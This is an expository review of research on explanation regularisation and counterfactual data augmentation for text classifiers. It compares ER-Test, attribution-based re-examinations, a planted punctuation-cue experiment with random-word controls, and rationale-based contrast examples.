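By 2022 researchers had mostly tested explanation regularisation in-domain, with mixed results. In *ER-Test*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) argued that it should be tested out-of-domain instead, and they assembled three kinds of test. The first uses other datasets for the same task. The second uses contrast sets, which pair test texts with edited, counterfactual versions. A classifier's consistency is the share of items for which it gets the original and all the edited versions right. The third uses functional tests, artificial sentences that check one ability at a time, such as coping with typos, negation or a change of name.

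The main tasks in ER-Test were sentiment analysis and natural language inference, which is deciding whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. For sentiment, ER-Test trained BigBird, a transformer that accepts long texts, on one-sentence film reviews from the SST dataset and tested it on Amazon product reviews, Yelp restaurant reviews and long film reviews ("Movies"). For inference, ER-Test trained BigBird on e-SNLI and tested it on MNLI. The experiments tried six explanation losses with three sources of attributions: attention in the top layer, the gradient multiplied by the input, and a separately trained extractor called UNIREX.

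The table gives selected results, with accuracy for sentiment and macro F1 for inference, both in per cent. SST and e-SNLI are the in-domain tests.

| Attribution and loss | SST | Amazon | Yelp | Movies | e-SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rationales | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 46.2 |
| Gradient × input, absolute error | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 78.8 | 52.4 |
| Attention, absolute error | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 76.9 | 50.3 |
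| Gradient × input, order loss | 94.4 | 89.5 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 79.1 | 55.3 |

Joshi and colleagues conclude that explanation regularisation does little in-domain and can bring large gains out-of-domain. The sentiment results with absolute error fit this conclusion well. For inference, most of the losses applied to gradient × input also raised the in-domain score by nearly three points, although none of those gains passed their significance test. The best loss also depended on the task. Order loss was better than absolute error on MNLI but eleven points worse on Movies.

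The gains on the other tests were uneven. With gradient × input and absolute error, consistency rose from 73.9% to 81.5% on the film-review contrast sets, but only from 16.8% to 17.5% on the inference contrast sets. The failure rate fell from 60% to 37% in a functional test that changed negative remarks into positive ones, but rose from 32% to 35% in one that changed positive remarks into negative ones and added distracting text.

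Chance probably accounts for some of this, since each figure is an average of only three training runs. On Movies, the runs without rationales had a standard deviation of 6.8 points, larger than the gain from rationales. Huber loss, one of the six losses, switches from squared to absolute error when errors are large. With attributions between 0 and 1 and the paper's settings, it never switches and always equals half the squared error, so using it is equivalent to halving λ. Yet with UNIREX, squared error gave 82.3% on Yelp and Huber loss gave 89.9%. Since such a small change in the setup can coincide with a difference of more than seven points, a ranking of the six losses means little.

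### Word lists instead of highlights

Highlighting every training text is expensive, so Joshi and colleagues also built rationales automatically. They combined two published lists of emotionally charged words and phrases into one list of about 170,000 entries, then marked every word on that list wherever it appeared in a review. This produced rationales for 93% of the training reviews.

On the unseen datasets, the lists did about as well as rationales made for each review. With gradient × input and absolute error, both scored 92.0% on Amazon, while on Movies the lists scored 95.8% and the per-review rationales 95.5%. Contrast-set consistency was two points higher with the lists. The lists were clearly worse only on the functional tests.

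For sentiment, then, the benefit on new datasets does not seem to require anyone to judge each text individually. A general list of words that matter, such as "dull" and "superb", may be enough. Suicide-risk posts are different because a warning sign like giving away a pet would not appear on a list of alarming words.

Word lists can also mark words that a classifier should ignore. To address the identity-term shortcut in hate speech detection, Joshi and colleagues marked the names of groups as unimportant and every other word as important. They trained on posts from a white-supremacist forum and tested on posts from the same forum, on tweets and on posts from Gab. Their bias measure adds up the absolute differences between the false positive rate for texts that mention each group and the overall rate, so lower is better.

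| Training | Forum (in-domain) | Tweets | Gab |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rationales | 1.11 | 1.64 | 1.09 |
| Squared error | 2.18 | 1.99 | 1.50 |
| Absolute error | 1.39 | 1.80 | 1.43 |
| Order loss | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.59 |

Two of the three losses in the table made the bias worse, as did the other two losses in that experiment, even though the rationales targeted this shortcut. The formulas suggest a reason. The rationales counted every word except the group's name as important, so squared and absolute error pushed the classifier to give high attributions even to "the" and "of". Order loss required only that the group's name get a lower attribution than every other word, which is much closer to what the researchers wanted. Order loss also raised accuracy on Gab from 89.4% to 92.8%.

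### How many rationales, and how much time

Joshi and colleagues then provided rationales for only 5%, 15% or 50% of the SST training reviews. Accuracy did not rise with the number of rationales, though it should have if they taught the classifier something cumulative. When reviews were picked at random, accuracy on Movies was 92.4% at 5%, 86.2% at 15% and 89.8% at 50%, compared with 89.8% for no rationales. The best method was to pick reviews in which the ordinary classifier's highest attributions were low, meaning that no word stood out. Accuracy was then 96.5% at 5%, which is about 350 reviews, and 93.5% at 50%. On the functional tests, only the full set of rationales beat having none.

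The last experiment compared ways of using annotators' time. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk took an average of 141 seconds to label a review, 110 seconds to highlight reasons for an existing label, and 263 seconds to do both. Joshi and colleagues started with 1,000 labelled reviews and simulated up to 48 more hours of each kind of work. On the unseen datasets, 30 minutes of highlighting helped about as much as 24 hours of labelling new reviews.

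That ratio is surprising, because annotators produce 16 rationales in 30 minutes and label 615 reviews in 24 hours. It arises partly because small batches of newly labelled reviews lowered accuracy at first, perhaps because the new workers judged sentiment differently from the original ones. On the contrast sets, consistency rose from 71.8% to 73.8% after ten minutes of highlighting, which covered five reviews, but the starting figure had a standard deviation of 6.8 points.

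With 48 hours the order was different. Consistency reached 78.7% with new labels and rationales together, 77.1% with new labels alone, and 73.4% with rationales alone. The last figure is doubtful because it matches the 24-hour result to every decimal place, and because 48 hours of highlighting would have produced 1,556 rationales when there were only 1,000 reviews. The experiment gives someone with a small budget some reason to ask for highlights first, but working out precisely how many labels a rationale is worth would take many more training runs. None of the annotators were experts, whose time costs more and whose rationales may be better.

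### Checking reliance with other attribution methods

Joshi and colleagues measured whether classifiers got more labels right, but did not test why. The natural explanation is that the classifiers had learned to rely on the words people mark. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz tested that explanation in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024), using a similar setup (BigBird, SST and absolute error) but with 15 training runs per method.

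Their design assumes that if a classifier relies more on the marked words, any reasonable attribution method should show it. If the increase shows up only in the method used in the explanation loss, training has changed the explanation but left the decision mostly unchanged.

They trained separate classifiers with three attribution methods: top-layer attention averaged over its heads; attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers to estimate how much of each input word reaches the output; and gradient × input. They then examined every classifier with all three methods and with two others that were too slow to use in training, ALTI and DecompX. ALTI follows how word representations mix in each layer's attention block and combines the results across layers. DecompX splits each representation into the contributions of the original words and carries these through the whole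 network.

They also trained each classifier in two ways. Joint training is the usual weighted sum of the two losses. Constrained training instead keeps the explanation loss below a fixed limit and minimises the classification loss within it:

minimise the classification loss, subject to explanation loss ≤ b

They set b close to the lowest explanation loss they could reach when ignoring the labels, so the constrained classifiers had to agree with the rationales almost as closely as possible.

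The first two columns of the table give macro F1 on SST and Movies. The others give the chance, in per cent, that a word inside the rationale gets a higher attribution than a word outside it on SST. Random attributions would score 50.

| Training | SST | Movies | Attention | Rollout | Gradient × input | ALTI | DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rationales | 94.4 | 91.0 | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 |
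| Joint, attention | 94.3 | 93.1 | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 |
| Joint, rollout | 94.1 | 92.7 | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 57.4 |
| Joint, gradient × input | 94.1 | 91.1 | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 57.6 |
| Constrained, attention | 94.5 | 90.6 | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 56.8 |
| Constrained, rollout | 91.1 | 89.6 | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 81.3 |
| Constrained, gradient × input | 91.6 | 75.8 | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 64.8 |

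Joint training on attention more than doubled the score for attention but barely changed the scores for rollout, gradient × input or DecompX. A layer-by-layer comparison showed that only the top layer had changed. The lower layers have already mixed information between words, so the top-layer position for "dull" can also carry information from the hashtag. A classifier can therefore put all its top-layer attention on "dull" and still base its decision on the hashtag.

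Joint training on the other two methods, rollout and gradient × input, hardly changed any attributions, even those it targeted. Both methods depend on the whole network, so lowering the explanation loss requires changes that interfere with classification, and at ordinary values of λ the classification loss outweighed the explanation loss. Constrained training with rollout shifted every measure, with DecompX rising from 57.5 to 81.3, but the classifier did worse on SST and on all four out-of-domain datasets.

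Ferreira and colleagues therefore conclude that relying more on plausible words does not seem to cause the out-of-domain gains. The classifiers that improved showed little sign of doing so, and those that clearly did got worse. Comparing individual training runs, they also found no correlation between plausibility and out-of-domain scores.

The gains were also much smaller than before. Gradient × input with absolute error, the combination Joshi and colleagues used in their experiments on the number of rationales and annotation time, had added 5.7 points on Movies in their three runs but added 0.1 in these 15. Attention did better, adding 2.1 points on Movies and 0.7 on Yelp. Those gains are about 1.6 and 2.4 standard errors, so the evidence for the Yelp gain is stronger. Ferreira and colleagues observe that most of the improvement comes from having fewer very bad runs, which would help explain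 why three runs could produce such a large average gain.

### How far the conclusion follows

The argument depends on attribution methods, which are imperfect. Ferreira and colleagues checked theirs with versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and ALTI and DecompX scored best. But these measures use cut-down texts, which can make a classifier behave oddly. The check also covered only the ordinary classifier, so it doesn't establish that the methods remain accurate after explanation regularisation.

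Every method detected the large change that training forced in the constrained classifiers, so the flat scores under joint training can't be due to insensitive methods. A large, general shift towards plausible words under joint training is therefore unlikely. ALTI did rise from 59.0 to 64.5 under joint training with attention, which Ferreira and colleagues consider a small effect. Some of that rise is expected because ALTI's calculation includes the top layer's attention.

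Joint training could have removed a shortcut without visibly changing the plausibility scores. Suppose a review has 25 words and the rationale contains five of them. The plausibility score compares each of the five with each of the other 20, which makes 100 pairs. If training moves one shortcut word from the highest attribution to the lowest, only five pairs change, and the score rises by five points. If that shortcut occurs in one review out of ten, the average over all reviews rises by half a point. That rise would be too small to notice in the table, but dropping the shortcut could easily affect a few per cent of predictions on another dataset.

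The constrained results have a different weakness, which is that forcing the explanation loss almost to its minimum made the classifier worse on every dataset. With rollout, the score fell by 3.3 points on the SST test set, 2.2 on the SST development set, and between 1.5 and 2.5 on the four out-of-domain datasets. The classifier therefore became somewhat worse overall rather than especially fragile on new sources, and a moderate increase in reliance might have had a different effect. This explanation fails for gradient × input, where the 15-point drop on Movies is far larger than the in-domain loss. Ferreira and colleagues varied λ between 0 and 100, but they used those runs to compare the two losses on SST, not to look for a middle setting that helps on other datasets.

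Kamp and colleagues compared how sufficient rationales were with how much attention regularisation improved performance. They found that highly informative rationales were not likely to help a model classify the text correctly. This result is consistent with Ferreira and colleagues' doubts and does not depend on comparing attribution methods, though the problems of measuring sufficiency still apply.

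Neither the original experiments nor the re-examination identified a shortcut in SST that fails on Yelp or Amazon, so it is unclear what there was to correct. The SST rationales also came from a heuristic, not from people highlighting their reasons. Ross and colleagues, by contrast, knew that the grey patches were a false cue, marked them exactly, and could see accuracy recover once the network stopped using them. Ferreira and colleagues have good evidence that the modest gains in sentiment analysis don't come from a wholesale shift towards plausible words, but such a shift might still help a classifier that depends on a known shortcut. Planting a cue in the text and then removing it would test for that dependence without relying on an attribution method.

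## Movie reviews with a planted punctuation cue: human rationales against random words

The sentiment experiments left open whether rationales help a classifier that depends on a known shortcut. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BERT, are you paying attention?* by planting a cue in film reviews. They trained some classifiers to attend to words that people had highlighted and, as a control that ER-Test lacked, trained others to attend to randomly chosen words. If random words help just as much, the improvement can't come from the annotators' reasons.

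### Four kinds of training

The experiments used BERT and DeBERTa, a later model of the same general type. Both models add a special token to each text and base the classification on it. Herrewijnen and colleagues took the attention from this token to every other token in the last layer, averaged it over the attention heads, and compared four kinds of training:

- human rationales, where the target favours the highlighted words
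- random words, where the target favours equally many words from the same text, chosen from the unhighlighted ones if possible
- uniform attention, where the penalty encourages the model to spread its attention over the whole text
- no regularisation

Whether the words were chosen by humans or at random, the target gives each chosen word about 2.7 times as much attention as any other word. This is a mild preference in a long text. The film reviews average 489 tokens (words or pieces of words), of which 33 are highlighted, so the human target puts about 16% of the attention on the highlights, compared with 7% if attention were spread equally.

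Herrewijnen and colleagues tried both targets with the four explanation losses from the previous section and with a fifth, which adds up the attention on all words outside the target. Each score is an average of three training runs.

### Random words often did as well

The table shows BERT's macro F1 on film reviews without any planted cue. The last two columns average the published scores over the five losses.

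| Training reviews | No regularisation | Uniform attention | Random words | Human rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| 200 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| 500 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| 1,472 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

With 200 or 500 reviews, random words brought most of the improvement that human rationales did. For example, with Kullback–Leibler divergence and 200 reviews, human rationales scored 0.75 and random words 0.74. Neither did better in every comparison. Human rationales scored 0.71 against 0.41 for random words with squared error and 100 reviews, but random words scored 0.92 against 0.81 for human rationales with absolute error and 500 reviews.

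Out-of-domain results were similar. After training on 500 film reviews, BERT scored 0.80 on Yelp reviews of local businesses when regularised using Kullback–Leibler divergence with human rationales, 0.78 with random words instead, and 0.53 without regularisation. After training on all 1,472 reviews, the three scores were 0.80, 0.80 and 0.79.

The comparison is even stranger on the short film-review snippets in SST, because highlights cover almost half of an average snippet and the "random" words are therefore often most of what the annotators left out. With 200 snippets and squared error, BERT scored 0.86 when trained to attend to those words and 0.87 when trained to attend to the highlights. Ordinary BERT scored only 0.37, close to the score for giving every snippet the same label. With 500 snippets it reached 0.85, and the advantage of either target nearly disappeared. Much of the gain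 therefore seems to come from cases where ordinary training had failed.

DeBERTa had less room to improve, since it already scored 0.91 after training on 100 film reviews. When it trained on all the film reviews, regularisation made it worse on other datasets. On a collection of product reviews, its score dropped from 0.64 to 0.40 with human rationales and Kullback–Leibler divergence, and to 0.37 with random words.

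Herrewijnen and colleagues also tested hate speech detection and stance detection (deciding whether a comment is for or against something). The stance test set has only 21 comments, too few to rank the methods. The published in-domain hate speech scores for BERT are identical to the SST scores, presumably because of a copying error. When BERT was trained on all of HateXplain and tested on three other hate speech datasets, it averaged 0.62 with human rationales, 0.61 with random words and 0.60 without regularisation.

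### Attributions that did not follow the attention

Herrewijnen and colleagues used SHAP to see whether classifiers relied more on the highlighted words. SHAP estimates a word's contribution from the effect of hiding or showing it in different combinations with other words. They scored agreement with the highlights as Ferreira and colleagues did, so random attributions would score 0.50.

When BERT was trained on all of SST with human rationales and Kullback–Leibler divergence, this figure rose from 0.49 to 0.83 for attention but fell slightly for SHAP, from 0.64 to 0.61. Ferreira and colleagues had found much the same with other attribution methods. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that the training changed the decision process only subtly, that SHAP did not detect the change, or both.

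### Noise as the explanation

If the content of the rationales hardly matters, the attention penalty may improve results by adding noise to training, as Herrewijnen and colleagues propose. A large model can overfit a few hundred texts, memorising them instead of learning what distinguishes the classes. An extra penalty that has little to do with the labels makes memorising harder.

They tested this by shuffling the labels of the training texts, which removes any real pattern connecting text and label, so a model can do well on the training data only by memorising it. Ordinary BERT began memorising after about 100 training steps and DeBERTa after about 70. The regularised models did not, and their loss curves looked similar whether the target was human or random words.

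The test shows that the penalty hinders memorising and that random words do this about as well as human ones, but it doesn't show that less memorising caused the gains on real labels. A model that scores 0.37 or 0.48 on a two-class task seems more likely to have never learned the task than to have memorised its training texts, and noise may not be why it improved. Uniform attention gave almost no benefit, so a penalty on attention is not enough by itself.

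### Earlier experiments with random targets

*Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Stacey, Belinkov and Rei, 2021) had already reported a baseline similar to the random-word one that Herrewijnen and colleagues describe as unexplored. BERT was trained on about 550,000 sentence pairs for natural language inference. Human rationales raised accuracy from 89.77% to 90.17%, while shuffling the target attention among the words of each sentence lowered it to 89.50%. On sentence pairs from another dataset, accuracy was 72.3% without rationales, 73.2% with them and 71.2% with shuffled targets.

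The two findings are compatible. With so many examples there is little overfitting to prevent, so the noise from random words may only do harm, while words chosen by humans can still help a little. Random words seem to substitute for human rationales mainly when labelled texts are scarce.

Attention regularisation had also looked most impressive when data was scarce. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) used the same collection of film reviews and found that human rationales raised BERT's accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5% with 600 training reviews and from 81.1% to 84.0% with 1,200. They did not try random words in that experiment. Accuracy tended to fall as they removed more of the highlights, but they didn't replace the missing highlights with anything, so the result doesn't show that other words would have done worse.

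They did use random words in a separate experiment, where BERT learned to imitate another model's decisions on film reviews. With 1,000 training reviews, it matched 90.6% of those decisions when trained to attend to random words and 91.5% without regularisation. Training a model to attend to random words therefore does not reliably help, even when the training set is fairly small.

The closest precedent for the noise explanation comes from models that answer questions about images. These models can often guess an answer from the question alone, because some answers are much more common than others. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) examined methods that train a model to be more sensitive to the parts of an image that people consider relevant. On a test set where the common answers differ from those in training, one such method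 raised accuracy from 40.1% to 48.2%, and to 48.1% when it used randomly chosen image regions instead.

Accuracy on the training data fell from 84.0% to between 72% and 74%. Shrestha and colleagues then dropped the image regions and used a penalty that pushes the score of every possible answer towards zero. Accuracy on the test set was 48.9%. General interference with training was therefore enough to weaken that shortcut, but it remains to be seen whether it would also weaken one in text.

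### A cue in the punctuation

To plant the cue, Herrewijnen and colleagues took 500 film reviews and altered 25%, 50% or 75% of them. They replaced every full stop and question mark in positive reviews with an exclamation mark, and every full stop and exclamation mark in negative reviews with a question mark. For example, "A lovely film. I cried." becomes "A lovely film! I cried!", and "A dull film. I left." becomes "A dull film? I left?" The words are unchanged, but a classifier can now label the altered reviews correctly from the punctuation alone.

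They then tested each classifier on three sets of reviews: a planted set with the same pattern as the altered training reviews, an unmodified set with the original punctuation, and a flipped set with the pattern reversed, so that positive reviews have question marks and negative reviews have exclamation marks. A classifier that used only the cue would score 1.00 on the planted set and 0.00 on the flipped set, and the cue would give it little information on the unmodified set.

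The researchers excluded exclamation marks and question marks when choosing random words. This makes the comparison stricter, because neither the human rationales nor the random words reward the model for attending to the cue.

The table gives macro F1 on the unmodified and flipped sets, for BERT with squared error and DeBERTa with absolute error. All scores on the planted set were between 0.95 and 1.00.

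| Model and target | 25% altered: unmodified | 25% altered: flipped | 50% altered: unmodified | 50% altered: flipped | 75% altered: unmodified | 75% altered: flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, none | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| BERT, random words | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| BERT, human rationales | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| DeBERTa, none | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
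| DeBERTa, random words | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| DeBERTa, human rationales | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.37 |

Here the annotators' choice of words did matter. With 75% of the reviews altered, ordinary BERT scored 0.55 on unmodified reviews, little better than guessing. With one loss, random words raised this to 0.57 and human rationales to 0.83. Human rationales beat random words with three of the other four losses. The exception was order loss, which scored 0.76 with human rationales and 0.77 with random words. Order loss penalises whichever word outside the target has the most attention. If that is a punctuation mark, the penalty reduces its attention whichever words the target favours, which may be why random words worked as well.

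The table also casts doubt on one of the baselines in the ordinary experiments. BERT without regularisation scored 0.74 after training on 500 ordinary reviews, but 0.89 on unmodified reviews after training on 500 reviews of which a quarter had the misleading punctuation. A false cue should not help, and the 0.74 had a standard deviation of 0.16, so a few bad training runs probably lowered it. If so, some of the apparent gain from regularisation at that size is due to those runs.

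### Why BERT improved on one test and not the other

With 75% of the reviews altered, human rationales raised BERT's score on unmodified reviews by 28 points and its score on flipped reviews by one point. BERT still got nearly every flipped review wrong, although guessing would have got about half right.

An example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a classifier adds up evidence and calls a review positive if the total is above zero. In one positive review, the words contribute +2, and the punctuation contributes +6 if it is exclamation marks or −6 if it is question marks. The classifier gets the planted version (total 8) and the unmodified version (total 2) right, but gets the flipped version (total −4) wrong.

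If the words contributed +0.2, the total for an unmodified review would be 0.2, and one stray question mark could turn it negative. Training that raises the words' contribution from 0.2 to 2 therefore makes a large difference when the cue is absent, but none when the cue points the other way.

BERT's scores fit this pattern. The rationales seem to have taught it to use the words without making it stop using the punctuation. Ross and colleagues' penalty worked much better on grey patches, but it acted directly on how the output responded to the patch. Last-layer attention is a less direct target because, by that layer, the positions of other words also carry information about the punctuation.

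DeBERTa relied less on the cue to begin with. Its score on the flipped reviews rose from 0.05 to 0.37 with human rationales and to 0.20 with random words. Even 0.37 is below chance, so the punctuation still outweighed the words in most flipped reviews.

The difference between 0.37 and 0.20 is also uncertain, because the published standard deviation for the human-rationale runs is 0.24, and with three runs a gap of 0.17 would not be unusual. The same 0.24 appears for all three shares of altered reviews, though, so it may be a mistake. With two of the other losses, human rationales and random words had identical flipped scores at 75%, 0.06 for one loss and 0.08 for the other. For squared error, DeBERTa's published scores are the same for both targets at every share, which suggests another copying error. Order loss gave the highest flipped score, 0.45 with human rationales, but the score on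 unmodified reviews fell to 0.69. The evidence that human rationales weaken the shortcut is therefore stronger for BERT on unmodified reviews than for DeBERTa on flipped ones.

BERT's improvement barely showed in its SHAP scores. With 75% of the reviews altered, training on human rationales with squared error raised the agreement between attention and highlights from 0.49 to 0.69, but raised SHAP's agreement with the highlights only from 0.54 to 0.55. A model's behaviour can therefore change a lot while its attribution score stays almost the same, perhaps because the punctuation marks are a small share of the unhighlighted tokens. This makes unchanged attributions weaker evidence of an unchanged decision process, both here and in Ferreira and colleagues' experiments.

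### Choosing the weight of the penalty

The five explanation losses differ enormously in size, so the same λ can mean very different things. Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore used a balancing factor b:

total loss = classification loss + λ × b × explanation loss

b = initial classification loss / initial explanation loss

If the classification loss starts at 0.70 and the explanation loss at 0.0007, b is 1,000. At λ = 1 the two losses begin with equal weight, and at λ = 10 the explanation loss begins with ten times the weight.

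For the ordinary film reviews, the researchers chose the λ with the best classification score on held-out reviews. The chosen values varied widely. For BERT with squared error, λ was 61.4 with 100 training reviews and 0.10 with all 1,472. The researchers recommend tuning λ separately for each task and dataset.

In the planted experiment with 50% of the reviews altered, higher values of λ clearly improved the flipped score with human rationales as the target. A developer who chose λ using held-out reviews with the planted pattern would miss this improvement, because nearly every classifier would score close to 1.00 on them. Choosing a good λ requires some test texts in which the cue is absent or reversed.

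### How much carries over to real shortcuts

The planted cue is unusually strong because it occurs at the end of every sentence in an altered review and always matches the label. Annotators also have no reason to highlight it, so training on their highlights steers attention away from it. In hate speech, by contrast, annotators often highlight the name of the group under attack, so training on those highlights could strengthen the identity-term shortcut.

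Less artificial tests would start from cues already in the data. *UNMASK* (2026) describes one way to look for them. A language model reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes recurring surface patterns that the task does not logically require. It also writes short code to check whether a text contains each pattern. Developers could use these checks to find texts that lack a suspected cue, though reversing a natural cue without changing the text's meaning is harder than swapping punctuation marks.

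Herrewijnen and colleagues note that most of their datasets consist of short texts with many highlighted words, where a penalty on attention may have little effect. The experiment with the planted cue used long reviews, but only one kind of cue, two fairly small models and three runs per setting. It gives good reason to compare expert rationales with random words before crediting the experts, and to test on flipped examples before concluding that a model no longer uses a shortcut.

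## Changing the training text instead of the explanation: masking, contrast examples and rewriting

In the punctuation experiment, an attention penalty taught BERT to use the words of a review, but BERT kept using the punctuation too. Explanation losses act on attention or attributions and leave the training texts unchanged. Developers can instead change the texts so that the shortcut no longer correlates with the label or the classifier relies more on the rationales.

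### Deleting a rationale

*Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007) trains a classifier with contrast examples. One author highlighted the phrases that supported the label in 1,800 film reviews, about 8.5 per review. For each phrase, the team made a contrast example by deleting that phrase from a copy of the review. A classifier that uses the right reasons should be less sure of the label on the copy than on the original, so the team required this during training.

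Their classifier, a linear support vector machine, gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review, counting each word once. A total above zero means "positive". Write w·x for the total of the original review, w·v for the total of the copy, and y for the label (+1 or −1). Training then has two requirements:

y × (w·x) ≥ 1

y × (w·x − w·v) ≥ µ

The first constraint is the usual requirement that the review fall clearly on the correct side of zero. The second is the margin constraint, in which µ is the required gap between the review and its copy. Training minimizes the size of the weights plus a penalty for each violation of either constraint.

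For example, an annotator has highlighted "the romance was enchanting" in the positive review "A slow start, but the romance was enchanting #fridayfilm". We set µ to 1 and give every word not shown in the table a weight of zero.

| Weights | "slow" | "romance" | "enchanting" | "#fridayfilm" | Review | Copy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the constraint | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
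| With the constraint | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The first set of weights classifies the review correctly, but mostly because of the hashtag. Deleting the rationale lowers the total by only 0.3. To widen the gap to 1, training has to raise the weights of "romance" and "enchanting". The hashtag is in both versions of the review, so the constraint does not act on it directly. Its weight can fall because the highlighted words now contribute most of the total and training penalizes large weights. If the hashtag helps classify many other reviews that have no rationales, it may keep a high weight.

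With 1,600 training reviews, the contrast examples raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%, or about seven more correct answers on the 200 test reviews. When only half of the reviews had rationales, accuracy was 91.7%. With 800 reviews, all with rationales, it was 89.3%, slightly higher than with 1,600 reviews and no rationales. Annotating 800 reviews with rationales might take about as long as annotating 1,600 without them, since highlighting roughly doubled the annotation time for three of the four people whom Zaidan and colleagues timed. The fourth took four and a half times as long.

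They also tried two simpler changes to the training reviews. Deleting all the highlighted phrases made an ordinary classifier worse, as one would expect. Keeping only the highlighted phrases made it even worse, so the unmarked text must have contained useful evidence too.

All of these tests were in-domain, and none compared the rationales with randomly chosen phrases. *Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification* (2010) reports that program-generated rationales helped as much as human ones, which fits the ER-Test result for word lists.

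### Rewriting until the label changes

Deleting phrases leaves unnatural text. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) instead asked crowd workers to rewrite each film review so that the opposite label applied, while keeping it coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One negative review called a scene "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and gave 3 stars out of 10. In the rewritten counterfactual version, the scene is "one of the wildest ever" and the rating is 8.

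Adding rewritten reviews with reversed labels to the originals puts any text the editors left unchanged under both labels. Suppose a hashtag occurs in 90 of 100 positive reviews and 5 of 100 negative ones, and editors rewrite all 200 without changing it. This adds 90 negative reviews and 5 positive reviews with the hashtag. Each class then has 200 reviews, 95 of them with the hashtag, so the hashtag no longer predicts the label. The editors don't need to notice the hashtag for this to work.

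The method does not stop a classifier from using a cue that editors change. A classifier that relies only on a rating like "3 out of 10" would get both versions of the sports-film review right, and training on the pair would reinforce that reliance.

Kaushik and colleagues trained a Bi-LSTM, a small network that reads text in both directions, on 1,707 original reviews, on rewritten versions of those reviews, or on both. The table gives the accuracy for each training set.

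| Training reviews | Original test reviews | Rewritten test reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Rewritten | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

A classifier trained on the originals did little better than guessing on reviews in which people had changed the parts that matter. Training on both versions fixed this without lowering accuracy on ordinary reviews. BERT had less to gain because its accuracy on rewritten reviews had dropped less.

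Kaushik and colleagues also collected rewrites for natural language inference, where BERT lost more than 30 points on some of the rewritten pairs. That dataset has a known shortcut. Although the correct label depends on how the two sentences in a pair are related, a classifier given only the second sentence still gets 69% of the labels right, compared with 33% for guessing. When trained on the second sentences from both the original and rewritten pairs, such a classifier did hardly better than guessing, which is good evidence that the rewriting removed the shortcut.

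Two other results suggest a weakness in the rewritten reviews. A classifier trained and tested on them scored ten points higher than one trained and tested on the same number of originals, so they seem easier to classify, perhaps because editors tend to make the same few kinds of changes. When two workers edited the same review, the positions they changed overlapped by only 25.5% on average, and by 16.2% in the longest reviews. A long review usually gives many reasons for its label, and each editor changed only some of them.

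### When editors change only some of the reasons

In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) attribute the mixed results of later studies mainly to partial editing. (A different Joshi worked on ER-Test.) In their example, the first sentence describes a woman standing beside her two children, who are eating pizza. The second says that the two children are eating something, which follows from the first. An editor changes "eating" to "drinking" in the second sentence so that it contradicts the first.

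Only the verb differs between the labels in this pair. The word "two" appears under both, so the pair doesn't teach a classifier to use it. If a test sentence then describes three children eating, the classifier may miss the contradiction. Rewriting makes every unedited word look irrelevant to the label, which is useful for a hashtag but harmful for a word that justifies the label and that the editor happened not to change.

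Joshi and He tested this by sorting Kaushik and colleagues' rewritten sentence pairs by the kind of edit. They trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 rewrites with a single kind of edit, and compared it with RoBERTa trained on 1,400 unedited pairs. The table's columns are the kinds of edit in the test data, and each figure averages five training runs.

| Edits in training | Word swapped | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Number changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
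|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Word swapped | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

A model trained on insertions was 79.3% accurate on other insertions, but only 55.0% accurate on examples where the editor had changed a negation, 14 points below a model trained with no edits. Training on phrase replacements carried over better to other kinds of edit, probably because the category is broad and covers many smaller changes. When Joshi and He included more kinds of edit but kept the number of training pairs fixed, accuracy on another inference dataset rose.

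They also analyze a simplified linear model. Under its assumptions, partial editing is worse than none when the features that editors changed carry less than about 77% of the relevant signal.

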